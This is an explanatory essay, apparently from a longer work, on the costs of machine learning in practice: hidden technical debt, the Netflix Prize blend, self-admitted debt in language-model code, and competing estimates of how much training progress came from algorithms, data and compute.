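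Retraining a multilingual model can change its output in any of the 9,900 translation directions, so each one needs testing again. Checking 100 passages in each at 6.31 minutes apiece would take about 104,000 hours, or a year's work for 52 people. Companies are unlikely to do this, so most directions will get only automatic tests. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents a language-model evaluator that matched experts at finding errors and cost about a twentieth as much. But the evaluator was tested on only a few widely spoken languages, and errors are more likely to go unnoticed in languages like Kazakh.

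The owner also pays to run the model for every translation, so a method that makes 36 calls to a language model for each passage costs far more than one that makes a single call. Smaller models such as Lumen are one way to reduce this cost. WMT also holds a contest for compressing translation models, and its 2026 findings are subtitled "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression".

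## Machine learning in production: Google's hidden costs and the Netflix Prize

Google's neural translation network needed much less code than the phrase-based system it replaced, but engineers still had to prepare its training text and deliver its translations. In 2015, a year before that change, Sculley, Holt and eight colleagues at Google explained in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* why such work can be a large part of a learned system's upkeep. In their experience, teams could build and launch machine-learning systems fairly quickly and cheaply, but found them difficult and expensive to maintain.

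Sculley and colleagues report from experience but give no figures for the hours or money that teams spent on upkeep. They concede that technical debt has no strict metric a team could track over time. Their paper is most useful for explaining how upkeep arises.

### Entangled inputs

The weight that training gives each input to a model depends on all the other inputs, so changing one can alter the effect of the rest. Sculley and colleagues summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

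Suppose an online shop predicts a product's daily orders from views of its page, and gets one order for every ten recorded views. Two of the shop's systems count the views, and on a typical day both count 1,000. A learning method that keeps weights small gives each count a weight of 0.05. The model then correctly predicts 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 100 orders.

The team that runs the second counter now stops it from counting automated visits, and its figure falls to 800. The new count is more accurate, but the model's prediction drops to 50 + 40 = 90 orders. If the team switches the second counter off, the prediction drops to 50. Retraining corrects either error, but it also changes the weight of the first counter, even though that counter hasn't changed. That weight rises to about 0.061 if the second counter reports 800, and to 0.1 if the second counter is off.

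Other weights would have fitted the original data equally well. With a weight of 0.6 for the first counter and −0.5 for the second, the model also predicts 100 orders from two counts of 1,000. After the correction to the second counter, it would predict 600 − 400 = 200 orders. An engineer comparing the two models only on past data would have seen no difference. XCON's maintainers had a similar problem with competing rules, but they could read them.

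Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly retraining a model without each input in turn, to find inputs it does not need. A model with 200 inputs requires 200 extra training runs, so cheap compute can save some human work. But in the shop's case, the test would show that the model could do without either counter as long as it kept the other. An engineer who removed both would leave the model with nothing to base a prediction on.

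### Dependencies between systems

One of the mechanisms that Sculley and colleagues describe is the correction cascade, in which a team adapts an existing model to a new task by training a second model to correct its output. For example, a shop might have a model that overestimates German sales by ten orders a day, and a second model that turns its output into a forecast for Austria. The second model learns to subtract those ten orders. If somebody then fixes the German model, the Austrian forecast becomes ten orders too low. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one model can make the whole system worse. The team can avoid this by giving the original model inputs that distinguish the two countries, or by building a separate Austrian model.

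Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners, especially if the model writes its predictions to a file that anyone in the company can read. The paper calls these teams' systems undeclared consumers. For example, a fraud team could compare the sales forecasts with actual orders and investigate products that sell suspiciously well. A better forecast would change which products the fraud team investigates, but the forecasters would not know to warn anyone or be able to tell who would be affected if they switched the model off.

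Data from other systems can change over time. A team can guard against this by using a frozen copy until it has tested the new version, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain both. Data can also disappear. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on products where it still relied on them.

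Hidden feedback loops are harder to find because they run through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Both learn from what visitors click. A change to the products alters the clicks on the reviews, so the review system adapts. The two systems may share no code or data. Trading models at two competing investment companies can influence each other in the same way through the prices they bid.

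### The code around the algorithm

Glue code moves data into and out of a general-purpose learning package. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent glue code, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. If a system had these proportions, and upkeep were proportional to the amount of code, replacing its algorithm with one that needed no upkeep would reduce total upkeep by at most 5 percent.

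A simple learning algorithm can therefore be part of an expensive system. The shop's model only multiplies each of two numbers by a weight and adds the results, but the shop has to maintain the counters, the code that collects their figures and the tests that check them. Sculley and colleagues think that writing a learning program from scratch may cost less than reusing a general package, because glue code ties a system to the peculiarities of one package and makes alternatives expensive to try.

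Configuration can also take up more lines than the program itself. It records which inputs a model uses and which dates its training data covers, among other choices. In one of the paper's examples, a system recorded an input incorrectly from 14 to 17 September. A second input does not exist before 7 October, and a third is unavailable when the live system runs, so engineers have to substitute two others. A mistake in any of these details can spoil a model or waste a training run, even though none of them involves the learning algorithm.

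Some settings go out of date when the model changes. A spam filter might block every message that scores above 0.8. After retraining, the same score may mean something different, so someone has to reset the limit. Sculley and colleagues suggest having the system learn the limit from separate test data, which replaces a recurring manual task with a little computation. They also recommend regularly deleting code left over from abandoned experiments, since such code apparently caused a huge loss at the trading firm Knight Capital.

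Sculley and colleagues want teams to reward engineers for removing inputs and reducing complexity as much as for improving accuracy. Stockfish's developers turned a similar preference into a numerical test. Sculley and colleagues set no threshold, but they say it is rarely wise to accept a "tiny accuracy benefit at the cost of massive increases in system complexity". Netflix had already faced a choice between accuracy and simplicity after running a public competition.

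### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It released about 100 million one-to-five-star ratings that 480,189 members had given to 17,770 films. Netflix (2009) counted more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries by the time it awarded the prize almost three years later.

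Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. It penalises large mistakes heavily, and lower scores are better. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, give Cinematch's error on the final test as 0.9525, the target as 0.8572 and the winning score as 0.8567. During the contest, teams saw only their scores on a separate "quiz" set of ratings, on which Cinematch scored 0.9514 and the target was 0.8563.

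The most successful single method was matrix factorization, which gives every member and every film a list of numbers. In a simplified example, a film's first number might reflect how much action it contains, and a member's first number how much they like action. The program multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and uses the total to adjust the predicted rating. Training sets all the numbers to fit the known ratings, so nobody decides what each one means. Restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network, did nearly as well.

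Netflix's own account is Xavier Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, from 2013. A year into the contest, the team BellKor won an interim prize by combining 107 algorithms for an improvement of 8.43 percent. The team reported more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix found that a weighted sum of the two best algorithms in the combination had an error of 0.88. If Netflix measured this error on the quiz ratings, those two algorithms gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that BellKor got from all 107.

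Combining programs helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose two programs each have an error of 0.90, and their errors have a correlation of 0.90. The average of their predictions has an error of 0.90 × √((1 + 0.90)/2), or about 0.877. If somebody then improves one program's error to 0.89 but makes it more similar to the other, raising the correlation to 0.98, the error of the average rises to about 0.891. Sculley and colleagues also describe this form of entanglement, in which improving one part of a system makes the whole worse.

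The winning team, a merger of three earlier teams, took advantage of this. In *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) explain that they trained many of their models one after another. They stopped training each model when its combination with all the earlier ones was most accurate, even if less training would have made the model more accurate alone. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) likewise found that fine-tuning a single program added nothing substantial to the combination.

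The team then used neural networks and other methods to combine different groups of models. The final prediction was a weighted sum of about 820 sets of predictions, some of which were already combinations. A few models used marginal information, such as the average title length of the films a member had rated, or the share of those films with a number in the title.

The table uses figures from Amatriain, Töscher and colleagues and Koren, with the remaining errors and percentages calculated from Cinematch's quiz score.

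| System | Error | Improvement over Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine alone | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorization alone | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Those two combined | 0.88 | about 7.5% |
| BellKor's 107 algorithms (2007) | 0.871 | 8.43% |
| 18 sets of predictions from the final blend | 0.8563 | 10.0% |
| Full final blend (2009) | 0.855 | 10.09% |

Eighteen sets of predictions were therefore enough to reach the target on the quiz ratings. Eleven of them combined other models, so producing the eighteen sets took considerably more than eighteen programs. The other 800 or so sets added less than a tenth of a percentage point. They were worth including in the contest because the team needed a safety margin in case it scored lower on the final test. Amatriain also notes that members rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction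 can be, and that this limit was fairly close to the target.

### Why Netflix did not use the winning blend

Netflix adopted matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine, and Amatriain reports that both were still part of its recommendation system in 2013. Even these two needed further work, because the contestants had built them for 100 million ratings while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and because the algorithms could not adapt as members added new ratings.

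Netflix also tested some of the new methods from the final blend, but decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting them into service. Amatriain does not give the size of the gain or estimate the effort, so outsiders cannot check the decision. But the blend would have been hard to maintain because the team had tuned many models to complement earlier ones. An engineer who changed an early model might have had to retrain dozens of others to get the full benefit.

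Netflix's business had also changed. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes a company blog post about the effect of streaming, which Netflix launched in 2007. People chose DVDs carefully because a disc took days to arrive and more than a day to exchange. With streaming, they could try several films in one evening, and Netflix could see which ones they finished. Predicting star ratings became only one part of making good suggestions. Netflix later replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, a change it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. If it had deployed the full blend, it would have had to rework or retire a system of hundreds of models built to predict ratings that members no longer gave.

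Even when members still gave star ratings, a lower error did not necessarily mean better suggestions. Koren describes a baseline that ignores individual taste. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above average and Joe usually rates films 0.3 below it, the baseline predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars. A more elaborate version, which allowed for changes over time and for how many films a member rated that day, reached an error of 0.9278, 2.5 percent better than Cinematch. But Koren points out that such a baseline cannot make personal recommendations, because it has no information about which kinds of film Joe prefers. The winning blend's lead over Netflix's two algorithms was about the same size. Its extra accuracy may have been more useful than the baseline's, but the error score alone is not enough to tell.

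Faster computers would probably not have changed Netflix's decision, because the reason it gave was the engineering effort. Faster machines could have run more of the 820 sets of predictions, but someone would still have had to understand how the models depended on each other.

### Measuring debt in language-model software

Researchers have since tried to measure technical debt in machine-learning software, mostly by counting comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut or unfinished work. A typical one reads "TODO: refine the prompt template". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. The comments show where programmers expect future work, but not how long it will take.

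Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, studied a collection of 93,142 Python files that use language models, which other researchers had compiled in January 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant text, they found 6,042 such admissions among 340,840 comments, or 1.8 percent. They classified 998 of the 6,042 by hand:

| Subject of the comment | Number | Share of the 998 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 66 | 6.6% |
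| Model settings, such as how random the output is | 45 | 4.5% |
| Software frameworks for language models | 43 | 4.3% |
| Cost of using the model | 21 | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning and examples in prompts | 6 | 0.6% |

Prompts were the largest category of debt specific to language models, but all five such categories together account for only 18 percent of the sample, so most of the admitted debt could have appeared in any program. Aljohani and Do also conclude that detailed instructions are the kind of prompt most prone to debt, because they made up the largest share of prompts with comments admitting debt. The study does not adjust for how common each kind of prompt is, and that share would also be large if programmers wrote more instructions than other kinds.

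*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 projects without machine learning. An automatic detector searched the comments in the current code and every earlier version for self-admitted technical debt.

| | Language models | Other machine learning | No machine learning |
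|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days before a project's first admission | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Admissions that programmers later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Files whose first admission they later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

By this measure, language-model projects have about as much admitted debt as older machine-learning projects, and somewhat more than ordinary software. But when the researchers checked 377 of the detector's finds in language-model projects, 166 of them, or 44 percent, contained no admission of debt. If that error rate holds for all its finds in these projects, the true figure is about 2.2 percent. The researchers did not check the other two groups. If 44 percent of the finds were wrong for older machine-learning projects and 29 percent for ordinary software, the difference between them would disappear.

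The timing figures are even less certain. The language-model projects were much younger than the others, so programmers had less time to remove old comments. The researchers also report that a typical file went 1,144 days before its first admission, but they selected projects from after November 2022 and finished collecting them in early November 2025, only about 1,100 days later.

Selvanayagam and colleagues also sorted the comments by stage of work. Deployment and monitoring accounted for 30 percent, initial model training for 23 percent, and evaluation for only 8 percent. The large share for deployment fits what Sculley and colleagues had described ten years earlier. The researchers interpret the small share for evaluation as a sign that this stage accumulates little debt. However, *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most debt in prompts goes unrecorded,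 because a team without tests cannot tell when a prompt has become worse. It describes prompts that nobody owns, phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, and test results known only to an employee who has left. It offers no measurements, but its argument is a good reason not to assume that a stage with few comments has few problems.

Neither count measures how much work it takes to move to a new version of a language model. Aljohani and Do mention that developers may have to adjust prompts after a model update, but they did not count such cases separately. Selvanayagam and colleagues classified 11 percent of comments as "model dependency debt", but that category covers code waiting for an update to an outside software library. A useful study would record how many hours teams spend on testing and repairs each time they change models.

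### Costs that move to the supplier

A general language model removes some of this upkeep and moves some to the supplier. A company that pays to use one no longer has to collect training data, select inputs or retrain a model for its own task. The supplier does this work once for many customers and includes the cost in its price. The customer still has to maintain the glue code, the prompts and its own tests.

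The model also becomes an unstable dependency that another company controls. Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort complaints into five categories, and its program can read only a one-word reply. A new version of the model sorts the complaints more accurately but adds a sentence of explanation, so the program can no longer read the answer. The shop can keep using the old version while the supplier still offers it, much as a team can freeze a copy of its data. The supplier cannot see all the programs that depend on the exact form of its model's answers.

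Flaws in the supplier's training data can reach customers too. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of research on programming with language models, points out that suppliers usually train the models, but organisations that add model-written code to their own software also have to deal with the consequences.

The measurements do not show how much upkeep customers save, because the sample mixes suppliers' work with the work that remains for their customers. Of the language-model projects that Selvanayagam and colleagues examined, 101 were tools or infrastructure and only 58 were applications for end users. Almost a quarter of the comments they sorted by stage concerned initial training, which a typical customer never does.

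The saving from switching to a general model depends partly on how often the supplier releases new versions. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ one person to maintain their own model, then switch to a general model that a supplier maintains with 200 people. If each company spends two working weeks testing and adjusting its software for every new version, two versions a year require 4,000 weeks of work, or 80 full-time jobs at 50 weeks a year. Total upkeep falls from 1,000 jobs to 280. With 12 versions a year, it falls only to 680, and with 20 there is no saving. Companies can skip some versions or have AI agents do part of the testing, but a supplier that improves its model more often can still create more work for its customers.

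## Training language models: how much came from algorithms and how much from compute

Companies have trained each new generation of language models with more compute while also changing their training methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each. Researchers tested SAT solvers by running new programs on an old machine and old programs on a new one, but nobody is likely to train a 2012 design at 2026 scale for a similar test. Instead, researchers compare published models statistically, or run small experiments and extrapolate. Their estimates of how fast training methods improve range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year.

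### Scaling laws

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A loss of 4.4 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1.2 percent, while a loss of 1.9 means about 15 percent.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022. It has this form:

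*L = F + a/N^α + b/D^β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other values to the results of real training runs. *F* is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model learns from more text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against the amount of training text.

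If the developer makes this trade well, the part of the loss above *F* falls by the same percentage each time compute grows tenfold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a slope in small experiments that corresponds to a fall of 19 percent. At that rate, halving this part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and split it into tokens differently, found a slope that corresponds to a fall of 30 percent, so halving it would take only about 90 times as much.

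### Gains that depend on scale

The compute-equivalent gain between two versions of Stockfish was a single number, 32. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from a better training method as a function, *f(C)*, because it may depend on how much compute the developer has. If the old method reaches some result with compute *C*, the new method needs *C/f(C)* to reach the same result. For example, if *f(C)* is 50 when *C* is 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method needs 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

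On a graph of performance against compute, where each step to the right means ten times as much compute, the old method is a rising line. A new method that needs a tenth of the compute at every scale is a parallel line one step to the left. If the new method's line is steeper, the gap between the lines widens toward the right, so the gain grows with scale.

The table gives an invented example of each. The fixed improvement always saves a factor of 10, while the saving from the growing one starts at a factor of 2 and doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

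| Compute the old method would use (FLOP) | Gain from the fixed improvement | Gain from the growing improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | 2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 | 8 |
| 10²⁰ | 10 | 32 |
| 10²² | 10 | 128 |
| 10²⁴ | 10 | 512 |

A university team working at 10¹⁶ FLOP would prefer the fixed improvement and might abandon the growing one as not worth the effort. At 10²² FLOP, a large company would save nearly 13 times as much with the growing improvement as with the fixed one. If the company adopted the growing improvement once and then increased its compute tenfold every two years, its algorithms would seem to improve by 41 percent a year, although nobody had invented anything new.

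### The 22,000-fold estimate

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Raw compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Ho's team used data on 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises.

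Estimates like this one attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. The remainder also includes the effects of anything researchers leave out or measure badly.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the individual changes behind the 22,000 between the LSTM and a modern version of the Transformer. The LSTM, the kind of network Google used for translation in 2016, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, a design from 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. The researchers replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time with an older equivalent, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

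Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. Changing the schedule for how fast the model learns made almost no difference. A better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) helped more, and so did better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range.

The gains also overlapped. If they were independent, multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the LSTM would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for changes they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, contribute a factor of about 2, better training text about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. The total is then about 76, and the 2024 estimate is 290 times as large.

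### How two changes could explain most of the gain

The missing factor could come from gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that loss fell faster with added compute for the Transformers. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. When they undid four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017, the rate at which loss fell with compute hardly changed.

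The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and relatively little into more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow in equal proportion, so that a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. Later researchers traced the error to Kaplan's small models, to parameters left out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of each run. The correction, often called Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model, adds no code to maintain. It makes little difference at the sizes Kaplan tested but more at larger ones.

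Gundlach and colleagues extended both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use a log scale because the gains multiply. A factor of 352 is about 2.5 tenfold steps, out of a total of about 3.5. Two changes make up 88 percent of the gain that the study accounts for. The remaining factor of 6.5, between 3,360 and 22,000, might come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in the slopes.

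The slopes are the weakest part of the argument. All the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the study extrapolates their line by about five orders of magnitude. Kaplan's mistake shows that a trend from small models can be badly misleading. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. More careful tuning might also have given the LSTM a steeper line, because developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs.

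If the result holds, developers with small budgets have gained much less from algorithms than the headline figure. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years. The yearly rate also depends on the baseline architecture. Modern mixture-of-experts Transformers gain about 63 percent a year over LSTMs as developers scale them up, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so the yearly gain there is zero.

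*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes this idea to an extreme in a simple model, where better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. If compute is 10 and the quality of the algorithms rises from 5 to 10, capability rises from 50 to 100. If quality then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until compute increases. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but the Transformer fits Sutton's argument well, since it is a general method that makes better use of extra compute and it produced the largest algorithmic gain in the study.

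### A comparison of 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 instead of running experiments. It leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had published how much compute they use for this.

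They estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, depends on its training compute, developer and release date. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69. With the same compute, models from the last of three periods had about twice the odds of models from the first. Doubling the odds through compute alone takes 7.5 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain from methods shared across the industry is 7.5. All of this gain appears between the first and second periods, so it is a poor guide to a steady yearly rate.

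Mertens and colleagues then applied their results to two pairs of models. The first pair is the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second pair has similar low scores, but the later model needed far less compute. The table gives contributions in log-odds, so adding 0.7 doubles the odds of a correct answer. The scores account for guessing. The contributions do not add up exactly because of rounding.

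| | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Similar scores: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | about 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

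Compute explains 77 percent of the earlier top model's performance and 88 percent of the later one's, which Mertens and colleagues round to 80 to 90 percent. Technique matters far more away from the frontier. In the second pair, shared and private methods contributed about equally and together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

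The frontier result depends partly on an outsider's estimate that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, a figure the company has not published. The estimate may be too high, because GPT-4.5 scored well below what the formula predicts from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said only that the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still the largest in the table. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without outside estimates, and compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

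The efficiency result is weak for a different reason, because the compute counted for Minitron 4B leaves out what was used to train the larger model it came from. Nvidia cut down that larger model and trained the smaller one to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Distillation can save an enormous amount of compute for whoever already has a large model, but it cannot replace the first large training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute.

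Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from artificial text resembling textbooks and exercises, which may give them an advantage on exam-style tests that does not carry over to other work. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Much of that difference may come from specialisation or fine-tuning, so a developer cannot necessarily copy it.

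The two studies cover different periods, which may explain why they seem to disagree about algorithms. By late 2022 nearly every developer was using Transformers, so Mertens and colleagues were comparing models that improved with compute at roughly the same rate, and adding compute was the obvious way to get the best performance. A 5,000-fold increase in compute would probably have helped an LSTM much less. As with SAT solvers, much of the progress required both the new method and the new hardware.

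### The dispute over the yearly rate

In 2024, Anson Ho helped estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. In a later essay for Epoch AI, his best guess is that it falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

Ho's essay also collects estimates by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025), by Aaron Scher, and by Ho with a different group of colleagues. The table also includes an experiment by Patel and Han, which tested better training data directly.

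| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (2026), small experiments | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), extrapolated | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
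| Scher (2025) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges express different kinds of uncertainty. Patel and Han's covers only one standard deviation of the noise in their experiment, while Scher's is an 80 percent range that reflects personal judgement.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress tend to come from choosing a level of performance and finding the model that reached it with the least compute at each date. Few models have known compute and comparable scores, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

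The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data, but the results depend on the model's assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. But the developers with the most compute may also have had the best methods, which makes the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the paper's estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

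Ho also finds a rate of tenfold a year hard to reconcile with what developers changed. At that rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and handles attention and word positions differently, but it is still recognisably the same kind of model as GPT-2.

Whether algorithms or compute contributed more depends on how fast methods improve, which is uncertain. Training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, they account for 41 percent of the combined growth on a log scale. If they improve tenfold, their share is 59 percent, and over Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold, it runs from 30 to 71 percent. This calculation assumes that the two contributions can be separated, which is doubtful if the best methods work only at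 large scale.

Policymakers still have to choose a rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing the 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. Some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. At 3-fold a year, a developer could match a model covered by such a rule with a hundredth of the compute after about four years. At 60-fold, it would take little more than a year.

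### Better data

Several researchers think that most of what they had called algorithmic progress is progress in training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. The training data for Qwen3, a later Chinese model, included vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which prepared it for the tests people use to compare models. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on a test about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody uses such a test.

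Companies spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Ho. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results.

Gundlach and colleagues could not test this themselves, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on clean encyclopedia articles might predict messy web pages poorly without being a worse model. They relied on earlier research, which found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although one newer dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain.

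Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided the problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. (Patel is the podcaster who had interviewed Sutton.) For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model design, including its training settings, and one public text collection. They trained the designs on the different collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

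At the largest scale, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from a much larger copy of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han describe the two improvements as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a design effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the compute savings they report overlap considerably. Multiplying the separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, while their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over six years. If a team had already adopted the newer data, the newer design would have saved it less compute than the separate figure indicates.

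The choice of test also affects the ranking. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based collection. Patel and Han think this is because their tests mostly consist of questions in ordinary English prose. A test of programming or legal knowledge might have reversed the order.

They also warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of each page matters a great deal, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many design changes were meant to make large training runs possible, by preventing the numbers in the network from growing out of control or the chips from running out of memory. Experiments with small models barely measure the benefit of such changes. Gundlach and colleagues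 found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with an older optimiser except in small batches, so the newer optimiser's modest efficiency gain understates its value.

Data probably explains some progress that scale-dependent algorithms cannot. Ho points out that capabilities improved a great deal in a recent year when training compute grew little. He thinks data and scale-dependent algorithms are both important, but he is not convinced that together they account for the rates of progress researchers have measured.

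The gains from better filtering eventually run out, since most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same copy of the web. Someone then has to write, buy or generate new text, which takes people as well as compute. That dependence on people was part of Sutton's doubt about language models.

### The price of more compute

Improving leading models by adding compute has become very expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 billion in two years.

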